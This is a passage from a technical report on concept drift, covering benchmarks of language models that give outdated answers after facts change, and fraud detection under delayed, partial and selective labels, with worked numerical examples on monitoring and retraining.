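Early benchmarks tested whether models could keep up with the news. StreamingQA (2022) covers fourteen years of time-stamped articles, RealTime QA (2023) regularly refreshes its questions, and FreshQA (2024) has 600 human-written questions on mixed topics. Newer benchmarks more often store both the outdated and the current answer, so researchers can distinguish outdated answers from other errors.

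*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) is such a benchmark, built from Vietnam's reform. The reform also abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen took the old and new units from official tables and generated 7,995 questions from fixed templates. Places that the reform left alone serve as controls, because a wrong answer about one of them can't be due to the reform. In the part that tests default answers, a scoring program marks a reply as correct if it names only the new province, as outdated if it names only the old one, and as "both" or "other" otherwise. Both authors labelled 200 replies without seeing the program's labels, and theirs matched the program's on 93% and 92% of the replies.

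*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes evolveQA, a benchmark based on dated reports from cloud companies and the World Health Organization. Accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed, and models that chose the current answer from a list often gave an outdated one when answering in their own words. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how well a model will answer real users.

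Reference answers also go out of date. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked the answers in three existing question sets by hand. In 76% of the annotation errors they found, the correct answer had changed since it was recorded. A benchmark with old references can mark an up-to-date model as wrong, so *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) scores agreement with the references separately from agreement with current facts.

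### Models that know the change and still give the old answer

Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. A typical question is which province Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, belongs to. The old answer is Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and the current one is Ho Chi Minh City. They asked each question in three versions: plain, with a recent date ("as of" a month and year), and with a mention of the 2025 reorganisation.

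A model counted as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half the questions that mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 of the 67 models did, but 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the questions that mentioned neither the reorganisation nor the date. Adding the date raised that share to as much as 100%. These 14 models had learned the new provinces but usually gave the old ones when the question had no such cue.

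The old answer is a failure in practice, even though the plain question uses an address from the old map and a model could reasonably take it as a question about the old province. People will go on writing old addresses for years, and a delivery company needs the current province.

Many products put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen found that putting the date in the question helped more. They asked about 80 old addresses without naming the province. With reasoning off and the date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. They added these single runs after seeing the first results, and they calculate that zero out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of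 up to 14%.

Testing a model only on the main fact that changed can also make it seem up to date when it isn't. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each named the successors of all 29 provinces that had been absorbed into a province with a different name. But when asked which new ward had replaced an old one, they were right 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively, even when the question mentioned the reform.

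*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found the same preference for older facts in four open-weight models. It covers only cases where the researchers could show that the model had stored the newer fact. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. But a date can't help if the fact changed after the training data ended, because the model never stored the newer fact.

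### Confidence, repeated answers and internal signals

A frozen model's confidence can't change when an office-holder resigns, but it could still be useful if models tended to be less confident about facts that are likely to change. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether models show this tendency.

Six open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered 3,511 questions about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company in a given year. The full history of each post came from Wikidata, a public database. The table shows three kinds of answer, with examples from Llama 2, whose training data ends in September 2022. Entropy is higher when the model is less sure.

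| Kind of answer | Example | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the fact hasn't changed | Mark Carney chaired the Bank of England in 2014 | 1.12 |
| Stale recall: an earlier holder | Thomas Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (correct: Luis Enrique) | 1.99 |
| Confabulation: never held the post | Slaven Bilić coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (correct: Jelavić) | 2.93 |

The entropy of stale answers falls between that of correct answers and invented ones, so an entropy threshold catches invented answers more easily. Elbadry and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile, and on average 55% of stale answers went undetected. About 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer. One model produced only 18 stale answers, so the figures for individual models are rough. The figures also cover only people who had left the post before the training data ended. Elbadry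 and colleagues classify the more familiar case, someone who left after the cutoff, separately.

Checking whether a model answers consistently doesn't help much either. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times, in this case ten. It is designed to catch made-up answers, which tend to vary between attempts. A model that has stored an old fact repeats it each time, so its answer looks reliable. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.54 for detecting changed facts, where 0.5 is chance. The other output measures scored between 0.49 and 0.54. Three methods that look for signs of truth or uncertainty in a model's internal activations scored between 0.53 and 0.57.

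This weakness may be partly because these small models also got many unchanged facts wrong, so their confidence was often low whether or not a fact had changed. A larger model that rarely failed on unchanged facts might give a clearer signal, but nobody has shown this for the questions in this test.

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the activations, using labels for whether each fact had changed. Its AUROC on new facts was between 0.83 and 0.95. They conclude that models contain an internal signal of drift separate from correctness and uncertainty. A model has no information about events after its training ended, so the classifier must have learned which questions tend to go out of date, perhaps because coaches change more often than owners and later years leave more time for a change.

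Their strongest test compares two models with different cutoffs on identical questions about facts that changed between the two dates. The earlier model's classifier gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, and wording alone can't explain the difference. But they trained each classifier on labels relative to its own model's cutoff, so the scores would differ even if the classifiers had learned only how long answers usually last. The classifier could still help an operator choose which answers to check, but it would miss changes that are unusual for that kind of fact, and it needs new labels whenever the typical rate of change shifts.

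Outdated answers should be easier to detect when the model has stored both the old and the new answer, because a detector can look for the conflict between them. But the conflict detector in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* performed near chance on people and organisations that weren't in the detector's training data.

### Medical and legal answers based on superseded guidance

Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions to test medical knowledge, based on differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question gives the year of the guideline. The options include the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two answers that match neither, and "I don't know".

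| Model | Current | Superseded | Either wrong answer | No valid answer or "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation about five times as often as the two other wrong answers combined, so most of its mistakes were outdated recommendations rather than random errors. The much smaller Llama model chose the superseded recommendation less than twice as often as the other two combined.

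Vladika and colleagues took 512 questions on which a Cochrane review had changed its verdict and asked eight models, released between 2023 and early 2025, to choose among "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of answers, while random guessing would give it 33% of the time. The models also did poorly on the current verdicts, so the test mostly shows that they didn't know the answers and is weak evidence that they preferred the old ones.

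Giving the model the new guideline solves most of the problem but not all of it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues collected 1,709 revisions of clinical recommendations and gave 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. A separate model judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included the whole revision. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions, gave a correct recommendation for 91.6%, and included the whole revision for 77.9%.

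Outdated advice probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 98.0% and 77.9%. Of the answers from Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, only 5.9% kept outdated content, but 41.5% left the revision incomplete. Longer recommendations were less likely to be complete, which suggests that the model often dropped details. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of its answers, found 144 incomplete, and judged 61 of those clinically wrong. Leaving out a restriction on who should get a drug, for example, can make an answer clinically wrong.

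Outdated content was most common when a guideline changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) and least common when it added a new one (3.0%), probably because a new recommendation conflicts with less old advice. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers barely changed.

There is less evidence on law. Phan and Nguyen cite VLegal-Bench, a test on Vietnamese legislation, in which models asked which article applied chose outdated laws over those passed in 2024 and 2025. The VLegal-Bench paper calls this "recency blindness". The problem may be worse for Vietnamese law than for larger legal systems with more coverage in the training data.

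### Web search as a repair

A common remedy is retrieval, where a system fetches documents, often through a web search, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Like recording a new treatment in the thousand-patient example, adding a current document makes the input different after the change, and the model can base the new answer on that document.

Hu and colleagues measured the gain on 144 difficult questions about changing facts, with and without search. The last two columns cover only the FreshQA questions.

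| Model | All, no search | All, with search | FreshQA, no search | FreshQA, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 57.1% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 42.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 34.7% |

Search helped every model, especially the strong ones. The overall scores understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the largest group of questions came from SealQA, whose questions were each revised until leading models consistently failed. The questions in the FreshQA columns are closer to normal, but the percentages imply there were only 49 of them, so one answer changes a score by about two points.

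To find out why the remaining answers were wrong, Hu and colleagues ran the model again with only the documents that contained the answer. If it then succeeded, they added the rest of the search results back. Most failures of the two best systems occurred at this last step, where the model had found the right document but conflicting ones led it to a wrong answer.

The researchers then built fixed sets of documents to see which kind of conflict does the most harm. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the right documents. Adding outdated pages with their true dates lowered this to 64.6%, and mixing in newer pages about a slightly different question lowered it to 55.6%. Accuracy fell to 43.1% with fabricated pages and old pages that carried a new date, and to 34.0% when the web addresses were hidden. So an old page does more damage when a website republishes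 it under today's date than when it keeps its original date. Models seem to judge pages largely by labels such as dates and web addresses. Swapping the web domains of true and false documents, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 23.6 percentage points.

A separate step that judges each document before the model answers raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% on the set with false pages and visible addresses. The same step lowered the score of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8%, so an operator should test it on the model in use.

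Documents inside an organisation cause a different problem because they may all look equally trustworthy. Retrieval systems usually choose passages by their similarity to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company extends a deadline from 30 to 60 days, the old and new policies are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline. The paper cites VersionRAG, which tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) found that several dated versions of a fact in the same prompt can mislead a model.

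A model can also keep its stored answer when the documents it is given include newer information. When Phan and Nguyen supplied both old and new passages about the reform, seven small models that didn't know about it gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions. Five models that already knew about it did so for at most 5%. These five were also larger or came from other developers, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on retrieval to keep a cheap model current, because the models that most needed the passages gave outdated answers more often even with them.

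In medicine, the gains from search tools were small. When Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two research toolkits, its accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one and fell to 76.6% with the other. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one percentage point in either direction. In one failure that Guan and colleagues describe, the system found the right guideline and then added web pages that contradicted it.

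### Checking answers before they expire

An operator can't check every answer, but some answers go out of date much faster than others. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) separates evergreen questions, whose answers are unlikely to change, such as the date of a battle, from the rest, such as the name of a country's president. As a rule of thumb, its annotators treated facts that had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years as established.

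For the remaining questions, a rough estimate of the risk is enough to set priorities. If a type of fact changes once every m months on average, and changes are equally likely at any time, then

chance that the answer has changed after t months = 1 − e^(−t/m)

A post that people hold for four years on average has a 22% chance of having a new holder after one year, and a post held for 18 months on average has a 49% chance. Multiplying these chances by the number of questions about each post helps decide which topics to check first. After a year, a topic with 1,000 questions a month about the first kind of post would produce about 220 outdated answers a month, and one with 50 questions a month about the second kind would produce about 24. The harm from a wrong answer should also count, so a drug dose may deserve a check before either. For elections and other scheduled changes, the scheduled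 date is a better guide than the formula.

Many changes arrive as a single event, such as a new guideline or a reform. The operator can follow the organisations that issue them and, after each event, list the questions it affects. That list should include the detailed consequences as well as the headline, since Claude Opus 5.5 knew every new province but only 65% of the new wards. The operator can then:

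1. Record the old and the new answer for each question, with the source and the date on which the new one took effect.
2. Put the questions to the deployed system in the words that users use, without a helpful date, and with search switched on if users have it.
3. Count how many replies give the old answer, and compare the error rate with that on similar questions whose answers haven't changed.
4. Search the logs for the old answer to find users who received it after the change.

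If the comparison in the third step shows errors rising on both groups of questions, the cause is probably a general fault, such as a broken search tool, rather than outdated knowledge. The fourth step works only because the operator now knows which wrong answer to look for.

A second model with web search could collect the new answers, but they would need checking. GPT-5.4 with search got 30% of the questions from Hu and colleagues wrong, and it might rely on the same republished page that misled the deployed system. A person can check the most important answers against the official source. The recorded answers also need their own review date, because after the next reform the test would otherwise mark outdated answers as correct.

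## Changed fraud tactics and outcomes that arrive late

An operator can look up which province a Vietnamese commune now belongs to, but not whether yesterday's card payment was fraudulent, because the customer may not have noticed it yet. A new fraud tactic may change the inputs very little, and the labels that would reveal it can take months to arrive.

### When the customer makes the payment

A payment made with a stolen card number often involves something unusual, such as an unfamiliar device or a run of quick purchases. Fraudsters can avoid most of these signs by persuading the customer to pay. The customer believes that a bank employee, a supplier or a relative is asking for the money, logs in on their own phone and confirms the transfer. The bank's record of that transfer can be identical to that of an honest payment of the same size to a new recipient.

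In *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues*, a master's thesis on card fraud, Tran (2022) writes that fraud is hard for models to detect because many fraudulent payments differ little from normal ones and fraudsters keep creating new strategies. When a new strategy produces ordinary-looking payments, such payments become more likely to be fraudulent, which is a concept shift.

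Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model flags 200 payments, and 80 of those are fraudulent. The table shows three ways the fraud could change.

| Per day | Before | 80 thefts stop | The same 80 fraudsters persuade customers instead | A new group persuades 80 customers as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100,000 | 99,920 | 100,000 | 100,080 |
| Flagged | 200 | 120 | 120 | 200 |
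| Frauds among the flagged | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Frauds not flagged | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The bank knows the same day how many payments were made and how many were flagged. It learns how many of the flagged payments were frauds once investigators have checked them. It doesn't find out how many frauds it missed until customers complain.

Flags fall from 200 to 120 whether the thefts stop or the fraudsters switch tactics. The drop would be obvious within a day, since chance alone moves the count by only about 14 either way, but an operator could easily take it as good news. On the day, the two cases differ only by 80 payments in 100,000, far less than the normal variation in a bank's volume. If a new group starts persuading customers, the number of flags doesn't change, although the share of frauds among unflagged payments rises fivefold, from 0.02% to 0.1%.

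A bank can make some of this change visible in its inputs by recording more about each payment, as the hospital did when it added a field for the treatment. For example, it could record how old the recipient's account is and how many strangers have recently paid into it. Payments that fraudsters persuaded customers to make may then look different from honest ones, until the fraudsters find recipients with an ordinary history.

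### How little a rare event can move the inputs

Write ε for the share of payments that are fraudulent, G for the distribution of honest payments, and F and F′ for the distributions of fraudulent ones before and after the change. Then

P_old = (1 − ε) · G + ε · F

P_new = (1 − ε) · G + ε · F′

The honest payments cancel out, so the total variation distance between the old and the new inputs is

TV(P_old, P_new) = ε · TV(F, F′) ≤ ε

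If 0.1% of payments are frauds and every one of them changes completely, the share of payments with any given combination of features changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the KS statistic of any feature is at most 0.001. In a KS test at the 5% level, a gap that small becomes significant only with about 3.7 million payments in each period. A large bank collects that many quickly, but with so many payments the test also flags the changes caused by every payday or popular sale.

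Standard indices have the same weakness. When fraudsters switch tactics, the flagged share falls from 0.2% to 0.12%, but the PSI over flagged and unflagged payments is only 0.0004, far below the lowest cut-off of 0.1. A count of flags shows the change much more clearly, because the 80 missing payments are 40% of the flagged group. For rare events, it helps to watch the few payments with the highest scores separately. This detects frauds that leave the flagged group, but not frauds that were never in it.

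Overall accuracy also barely reflects the damage, because fraud is rare. Before the switch, the model is wrong about 120 honest payments and 20 frauds, so it is 99.86% accurate. Afterwards it is wrong about 120 honest payments and 100 frauds, so it is 99.78% accurate. Accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points, while recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, falls from 80% to zero. A rule that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate in both periods.

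### How long the outcome takes

Verification latency is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, distinguish three kinds:

- **Null latency:** the label arrives immediately.
- **Intermediate latency:** the label arrives after a finite delay.
- **Extreme latency:** the label never arrives.

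*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) makes the same division using the delay d between a case's arrival and its label's arrival. d can be zero, positive or infinite, and a positive delay can be constant or vary at random. Many studies of drift detection, including the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, assume that d is zero (null latency).

Delays vary widely. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives weeks for a disputed card payment and months for a loan default. Outcomes for the scorecard in du Pisanie and colleagues' example took twelve months. A diagnosis that depends on a laboratory test may be available within hours. But for the heart failure and stroke models that Lee and colleagues studied, a patient counted as healthy only after the prediction window, up to 360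 days, had passed.

When a model predicts whether a change to a program contains a bug, developers can label the change defective once somebody finds the bug. Nothing ever confirms that a change is clean, so developers have to choose a waiting period after which they treat it as clean.

Payments have the same asymmetry, because customers dispute fraudulent payments but don't confirm honest ones. The bank therefore treats undisputed payments as honest after some cut-off, which affects the measured fraud rate. Suppose a bank has 100 frauds a day, and customers report 60 of them within 30 days and nearly all within 90. With a 30-day cut-off, the bank will count only 60. If it compares last month with an older month whose labels are complete, fraud will seem to have fallen by 40%.

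Comparing each month's fraud count at the same age avoids this error, but only while customers take as long as before to report. Someone who believes they have made a good investment may not complain for months. Suppose customers report only 30% of persuaded payments within 30 days. After the 80 fraudsters switch tactics, the bank counts 60% of the remaining 20 thefts and 30% of the 80 persuaded payments, for a total of 36 frauds a day. The count at 30 days has fallen from 60 to 36, although the true number is still 100 a day. Together with the drop in flags, this fall would look like strong evidence that the thieves had given up.

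### A few labels at once and the rest later

In the fraud setting that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators label a few alerts immediately, and the remaining labels arrive later. The early labels show whether flagged payments are still frauds, but the frauds that the model missed become visible only when the later labels arrive.

Suppose the bank's investigators check 50 of the 200 flagged payments each day and find about 20 frauds. If the fraudsters switch to persuading customers, that number drops to zero. The investigators will notice on the first day, but they won't know whether fraud has stopped or moved. If a new group starts persuading customers while the original fraudsters carry on as before, the investigators will still find about 20 frauds a day, and the 80 additional frauds will appear only in the later labels.

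Among the checked alerts, 40% are frauds, compared with 0.1% of all payments. If an analyst simply pooled this week's alerts with older, complete data, fraud would look far more common in the recent period than it was. A model refitted on that pool could also learn to treat traits of recent payments as signs of fraud.

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, analysed when a change is detectable before the labels arrive. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, summarise the result in four cases:

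| | Inputs change | Inputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the outcome changes | Observable | Unobservable |
| Link to the outcome stays the same | Observable | No drift |

This agrees with the two-worlds argument. When the inputs and their link to the outcome both change, only the change in the inputs is observable before the labels arrive. For example, the drop from 200 flags to 120 doesn't by itself show whether the risk of unflagged payments has changed. The change in the link stays unobservable until the labels arrive, or permanently if they never do.

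Once labels arrive, an operator still has to distinguish an increase in fraud from a change in the kind of fraud. If thefts of the usual kind double before Christmas, a model that used to flag 80 frauds and miss 20 now flags 160 and misses 40. Its recall (the share of frauds it flags) is still 80%, but it makes more errors, so a detector that tracks the error rate may raise an alarm. Prati and de Faria propose monitoring recall and specificity (the share of honest payments that the model leaves alone) instead of overall errors. Neither rate changes when fraud becomes more or less common but keeps the same characteristics, which is called label shift. In their tests, detectors based on these two rates raised no excess false alarms under label shift, while error-rate detectors did. They add that a change in recall is hard to detect when the outcome is rare.

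### When an alarm becomes possible

Suppose the concept shifts on day 0. The first case after the shift receives its label after L days, and from then on r such labels arrive each day. If a test needs n of them, the earliest reliable alarm comes after roughly

T = L + n / r

days. For the thousand patients, 205 labels give a one-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 88% to 82%, a figure that depends on the size of the fall. With a latency of 90 days and 20 labels a day,

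T = 90 + 205 / 20 ≈ 100 days

Nearly all of that is waiting. The table shows what an operator gains by changing either quantity.

| Latency | Labels a day | Days until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 20 | 100 |
| 90 days | 40 | 95 |
| 90 days | 200 | 91 |
| 30 days | 20 | 40 |
| 10 days | 20 | 20 |
| None | 20 | 10 |

Increasing the number of labels tenfold saves nine days, while cutting the latency to 30 days saves 60. When outcomes take months, money is therefore usually better spent on getting some labels earlier than on getting more late ones. Early signals such as customer disputes can help, although they aren't always correct.

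The formula assumes that the test uses only cases from after the shift. If the monitor averages over a long window, the older labels dilute the change and the alarm comes later. The formula also assumes a fixed delay. If delays are spread evenly between 30 and 90 days, 205 labels will have arrived after about 65 days, five days sooner than with a constant delay of 60 days, because some labels take less than 60 days. But these early labels may not represent the rest, since they can miss customers who take longer to realise that someone has deceived them.

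For rare events, the number of labels can matter as much as the latency. Prati and de Faria calculate how many recent cases a monitor must keep so that at least one verified case of a rare class is likely to be among them. Let p be the share of the class, b the share of cases that receive a label at random, Δ the latency measured in cases, and δ the accepted chance of finding none. The window must contain at least

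W = Δ + ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p · b))

cases. Suppose 0.1% of payments are frauds, the bank labels a random 2%, and it accepts a 5% chance of finding no fraud. The second term is then about 150,000 payments. At a bank with 100,000 payments a day, that adds a day and a half to the 90-day wait. At a shop with 1,000 payments a day, it adds 150 days, and the result is a single confirmed fraud, which is far too few to measure a change.

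After an alarm, the bank still has to retrain the model and get it approved. If that takes another four weeks, the bank uses the old model for 128 days after the change. In the example where the 80 fraudsters switch tactics, the old model would miss about 10,000 additional frauds in that time. If fraudsters change tactics every four months, every new model will be out of date by the day it goes into service.

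### What delays did to detectors and retraining in tests

Experiments show that late labels slow detection and recovery. Alencar and colleagues simulated a stream of 100,000 cases with an abrupt change after every 20,000, and reset the model whenever the detector ADWIN raised an alarm. Delaying the labels impaired detection substantially, lowered accuracy and lengthened recovery after each change. An earlier simulation study, *The impact of latency on online classification learning* (2010), also found that large random delays could cause a substantial loss of accuracy after a change, followed by slow recovery.

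Parreira and Prati (2026) tested eleven datasets at seven levels of latency. Prati and de Faria report that measured predictive performance got worse as latency increased. The delay makes alarms later, which is a monitoring problem, but it also means that models train on labels describing an older state of the world, which is not. This trend doesn't separate the two effects.

Castellani and colleagues tested how detection depends on the number of labels and how late they arrive. In their setting, human experts label some of the cases on request, and the labels arrive after a random delay. On one artificial stream of 4,000 cases, ADWIN performed well only if the experts labelled more than a quarter of the cases and the delay was under 200 cases. Otherwise it missed the change or detected it after the model had already recovered.

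Castellani and colleagues then switched to a detector that compares input distributions and needs no labels, and it found the changes promptly. That result doesn't carry over to fraud that looks ordinary, because they created the changes by corrupting the most informative features, so the inputs changed whenever the model got worse.

Their framework also uses more of the labelling budget right after an alarm. With their settings, experts label at four times the usual rate for about 143 cases and at half the usual rate for the next 857, so the total stays the same. This improved accuracy considerably. In the timing formula, though, a fourfold rate shortens only the second term, from about ten days to under three, and leaves the 90 days unchanged.

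The most realistic evidence on retraining comes from *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, a study by Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues with the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas. They studied a model that predicts whether a transaction will be accepted or refused. For security reasons, they built their own version following the bank's instructions. The dataset contained 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years. At the bank, a label typically takes 10 days to arrive, and checking and approving a new model takes another 28. The labels are acceptances and refusals, not confirmed frauds, so the study measures the effect of delay on a real financial system but not on fraud detection.

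Simonetto and colleagues compared 15 drift detectors with retraining at fixed intervals, and scored each by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. Without delays, the best strategy reached 0.5909. With the bank's delays, the best reached 0.5871. They estimate that an MCC difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so this drop of 0.0038 corresponds to about 1,100.

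The paper's main result is that ignoring the delays overstates, by up to 39.86%, how well detectors limit the loss of performance. That percentage can't be the gap between the scores themselves, since 0.5909 is less than 1% above 0.5871. It would fit a comparison of the gains over a model that is never retrained. If that model scored about 0.578, retraining would add 0.0133 without delays and 0.0095 with them, a difference of 40%. The overstatement is therefore large relative to the benefit of retraining, which is modest.

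Delays also changed which strategy was best. Simonetto and colleagues looked for settings that no other setting beat on both the score and the number of retrainings. One detector, HDDM-W, had two such settings without delays and 17 with them, while one version of another, KSWIN, went from one to none. A bank that chose its detector in a test with immediate labels could easily choose the wrong one. Error-based detectors were most useful when the bank could retrain many times. HDDM-W did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule with 136, but with up to seven retrainings, a fixed schedule was better.

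The study also used a public dataset of electricity prices, recorded every half hour for 943 days. With the bank's delays of 10 and 28 days, no retraining strategy did better than keeping the original model. When labels took one day and approval took nine, detectors based on errors gave the best results for 12 or more retrainings. If the relationship between inputs and prices changes faster than the model can be retrained, each new model is already out of date when it goes into use.

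### Filling the gap with the model's own estimates

An operator could use a provisional value for each missing label instead of waiting. Prati and de Faria propose counting a pending case according to the model's calibrated probabilities and replacing this value when the true label arrives. For a payment with a 30% risk of fraud, the monitor would first record 0.3 of a fraud and 0.7 of an honest payment. The calibration uses the labels that have already arrived.

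For the thousand patients, this provisional estimate misses the concept shift at first, just as average confidence does. Immediately after the shift, all the new cases are pending, and the estimated accuracy is 88%. Once half the cases in the window have labels, the verified half shows an accuracy of 82%. If the calibration hasn't adjusted yet, the pending half still contributes 88%, and the combined estimate is 85%. Prati and de Faria note that if labels take longer to arrive than the length of the monitor's window, the estimate depends entirely on the model's own confidence.

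The method is more useful when the risks are stable and the mix of cases changes, because the provisional values then reflect the new mix immediately. In experiments with simulated label delays, it recovered recall in some real settings but only partially corrected precision and specificity. It also did not fully recover recall on a public dataset of card payments. Where the delay depended on the outcome, the labels that had arrived included too many cases from whichever class is labelled first, which biased the calibration.

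### Payments that never get a label

If the bank blocks a flagged payment, the customer has no loss to report, and the bank may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels, because the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Lending has the same problem, since a rejected applicant has no loan to default on.

Selective labels can hide a concept shift even if every other label arrives instantly. Suppose the bank now blocks all 200 flagged payments, so it doesn't observe their outcomes. Honest customers then start to shop in ways the model associates with fraud, while some of the thieves give up.

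| Per day | Before | After | Does the bank learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 200 | 200 | Yes |
| Frauds among the blocked | 80 | 40 | No |
| Payments approved | 99,800 | 99,800 | Yes |
| Frauds among the approved | 20 | 20 | Yes, after some time |

The share of blocked payments that are frauds has fallen from 40% to 20%, and the bank is turning away 160 honest customers a day instead of 120. But all the information the bank receives, including the labels, has the same distribution in both periods, so the two-worlds argument applies again.

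Retraining on the observed labels doesn't correct the error either, because the approved payments contain no evidence about the blocked ones. If the bank labels every blocked payment as confirmed fraud, the new model will be trained as if every block had been correct.

Asking the customer is an easy way to get some of these labels, and it often works for stolen card details. It works less well when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to make the payment, because the customer believes the payment is genuine and will probably confirm it. This produces a wrong label immediately, and the correct one arrives months later.

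A more reliable remedy is to release a small random share of the flagged payments and wait for their outcomes. Prati and de Faria describe such a system for credit, in which the lender observes the outcome of every approved case and, with a fixed probability, that of each rejected case. If the bank flags 200 payments a day and releases 2% of them, it releases four a day, or 120 over 30 days. Each released payment represents 1/0.02 = 50 flagged ones. If 48 of the 120 turn out to be frauds, the estimate is 48 · 50 = 2,400 frauds among the 6,000 flagged payments, or 40%.

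The cost is the fraud that the bank knowingly allows. At a fraud rate of 40%, four released payments a day contain 1.6 frauds on average, or 584 a year. If each costs €200, the sample costs about €117,000 a year. The sample lets the bank detect when its flags have become less accurate. With the same error rates as in the test with 205 labels, the bank needs only 33 released payments to detect a fall in the fraud rate from 40% to 20%, because this change is much larger than the one in that test. The next table assumes a latency of 90 days.

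| Share released | Payments released a day | Frauds let through a year | Days until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2,920 | 92 |
| 2% | 4 | 584 | 98 |
| 1% | 2 | 292 | 107 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 146 | 123 |

Sampling 1% of the flagged payments instead of 10% cuts the cost by 90% and delays the alarm by 15 days. The delay is short because most of the time before the alarm is spent waiting for outcomes, which takes equally long for either sample. Detecting a smaller change in the fraud rate would require many more payments, so the delay from using a smaller sample would be longer.

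The bank can lower the cost further by releasing small payments more often than large ones. It could release 4% of flagged payments under €100 and 0.5% of the others, then count each released payment as 25 or 200 flagged ones, respectively. The estimate stays unbiased if the bank knows these probabilities, but it becomes noisier because each fraud found among the larger payments counts as 200. Prati and de Faria point out that the probability of release must be above zero for every group of payments the bank wants to estimate. If it never releases a payment over €1,000, the sample contains no information about flagged payments of that size.

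The draw also has to be random. If staff choose which payments to release, they will probably pick the ones that look harmless, and the measured fraud rate will be too low. Even with a random draw, some losses may be unacceptable. A bank can refund the victim of a €50 fraud, but a customer who transfers their savings to a fraudster suffers harm that a refund may not repair. To get each label from the rejected group, a lender has to lend to someone its model rated a bad risk. At €5,000 a loan, with a 30% default rate and half the money lost on each default, the lender would lose €75,000 on 100 such loans before interest, and would still have to wait a year for the outcomes.

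## Early signals that stand in for the true outcome

A lender waits a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted, but within a month or two it can see whether the borrower has missed a payment. A signal like this, which arrives before the true outcome and is related to it, is called a proxy outcome. Customer disputes and clinicians' decisions to override an alert are also proxy outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists other medical examples, such as billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome.

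### What a proxy has to do

A proxy can reveal a pure concept shift only if it contains information about the outcome that the inputs don't. Its relationship to the outcome also has to stay the same, or a change in the proxy may not reflect a change in the outcome.

Suppose a confirmed diagnosis for the thousand patients takes 90 days, and a proxy arrives after a week. It fires for 70% of ill patients and for 10% of the others. If a share p of the flagged patients are ill, then

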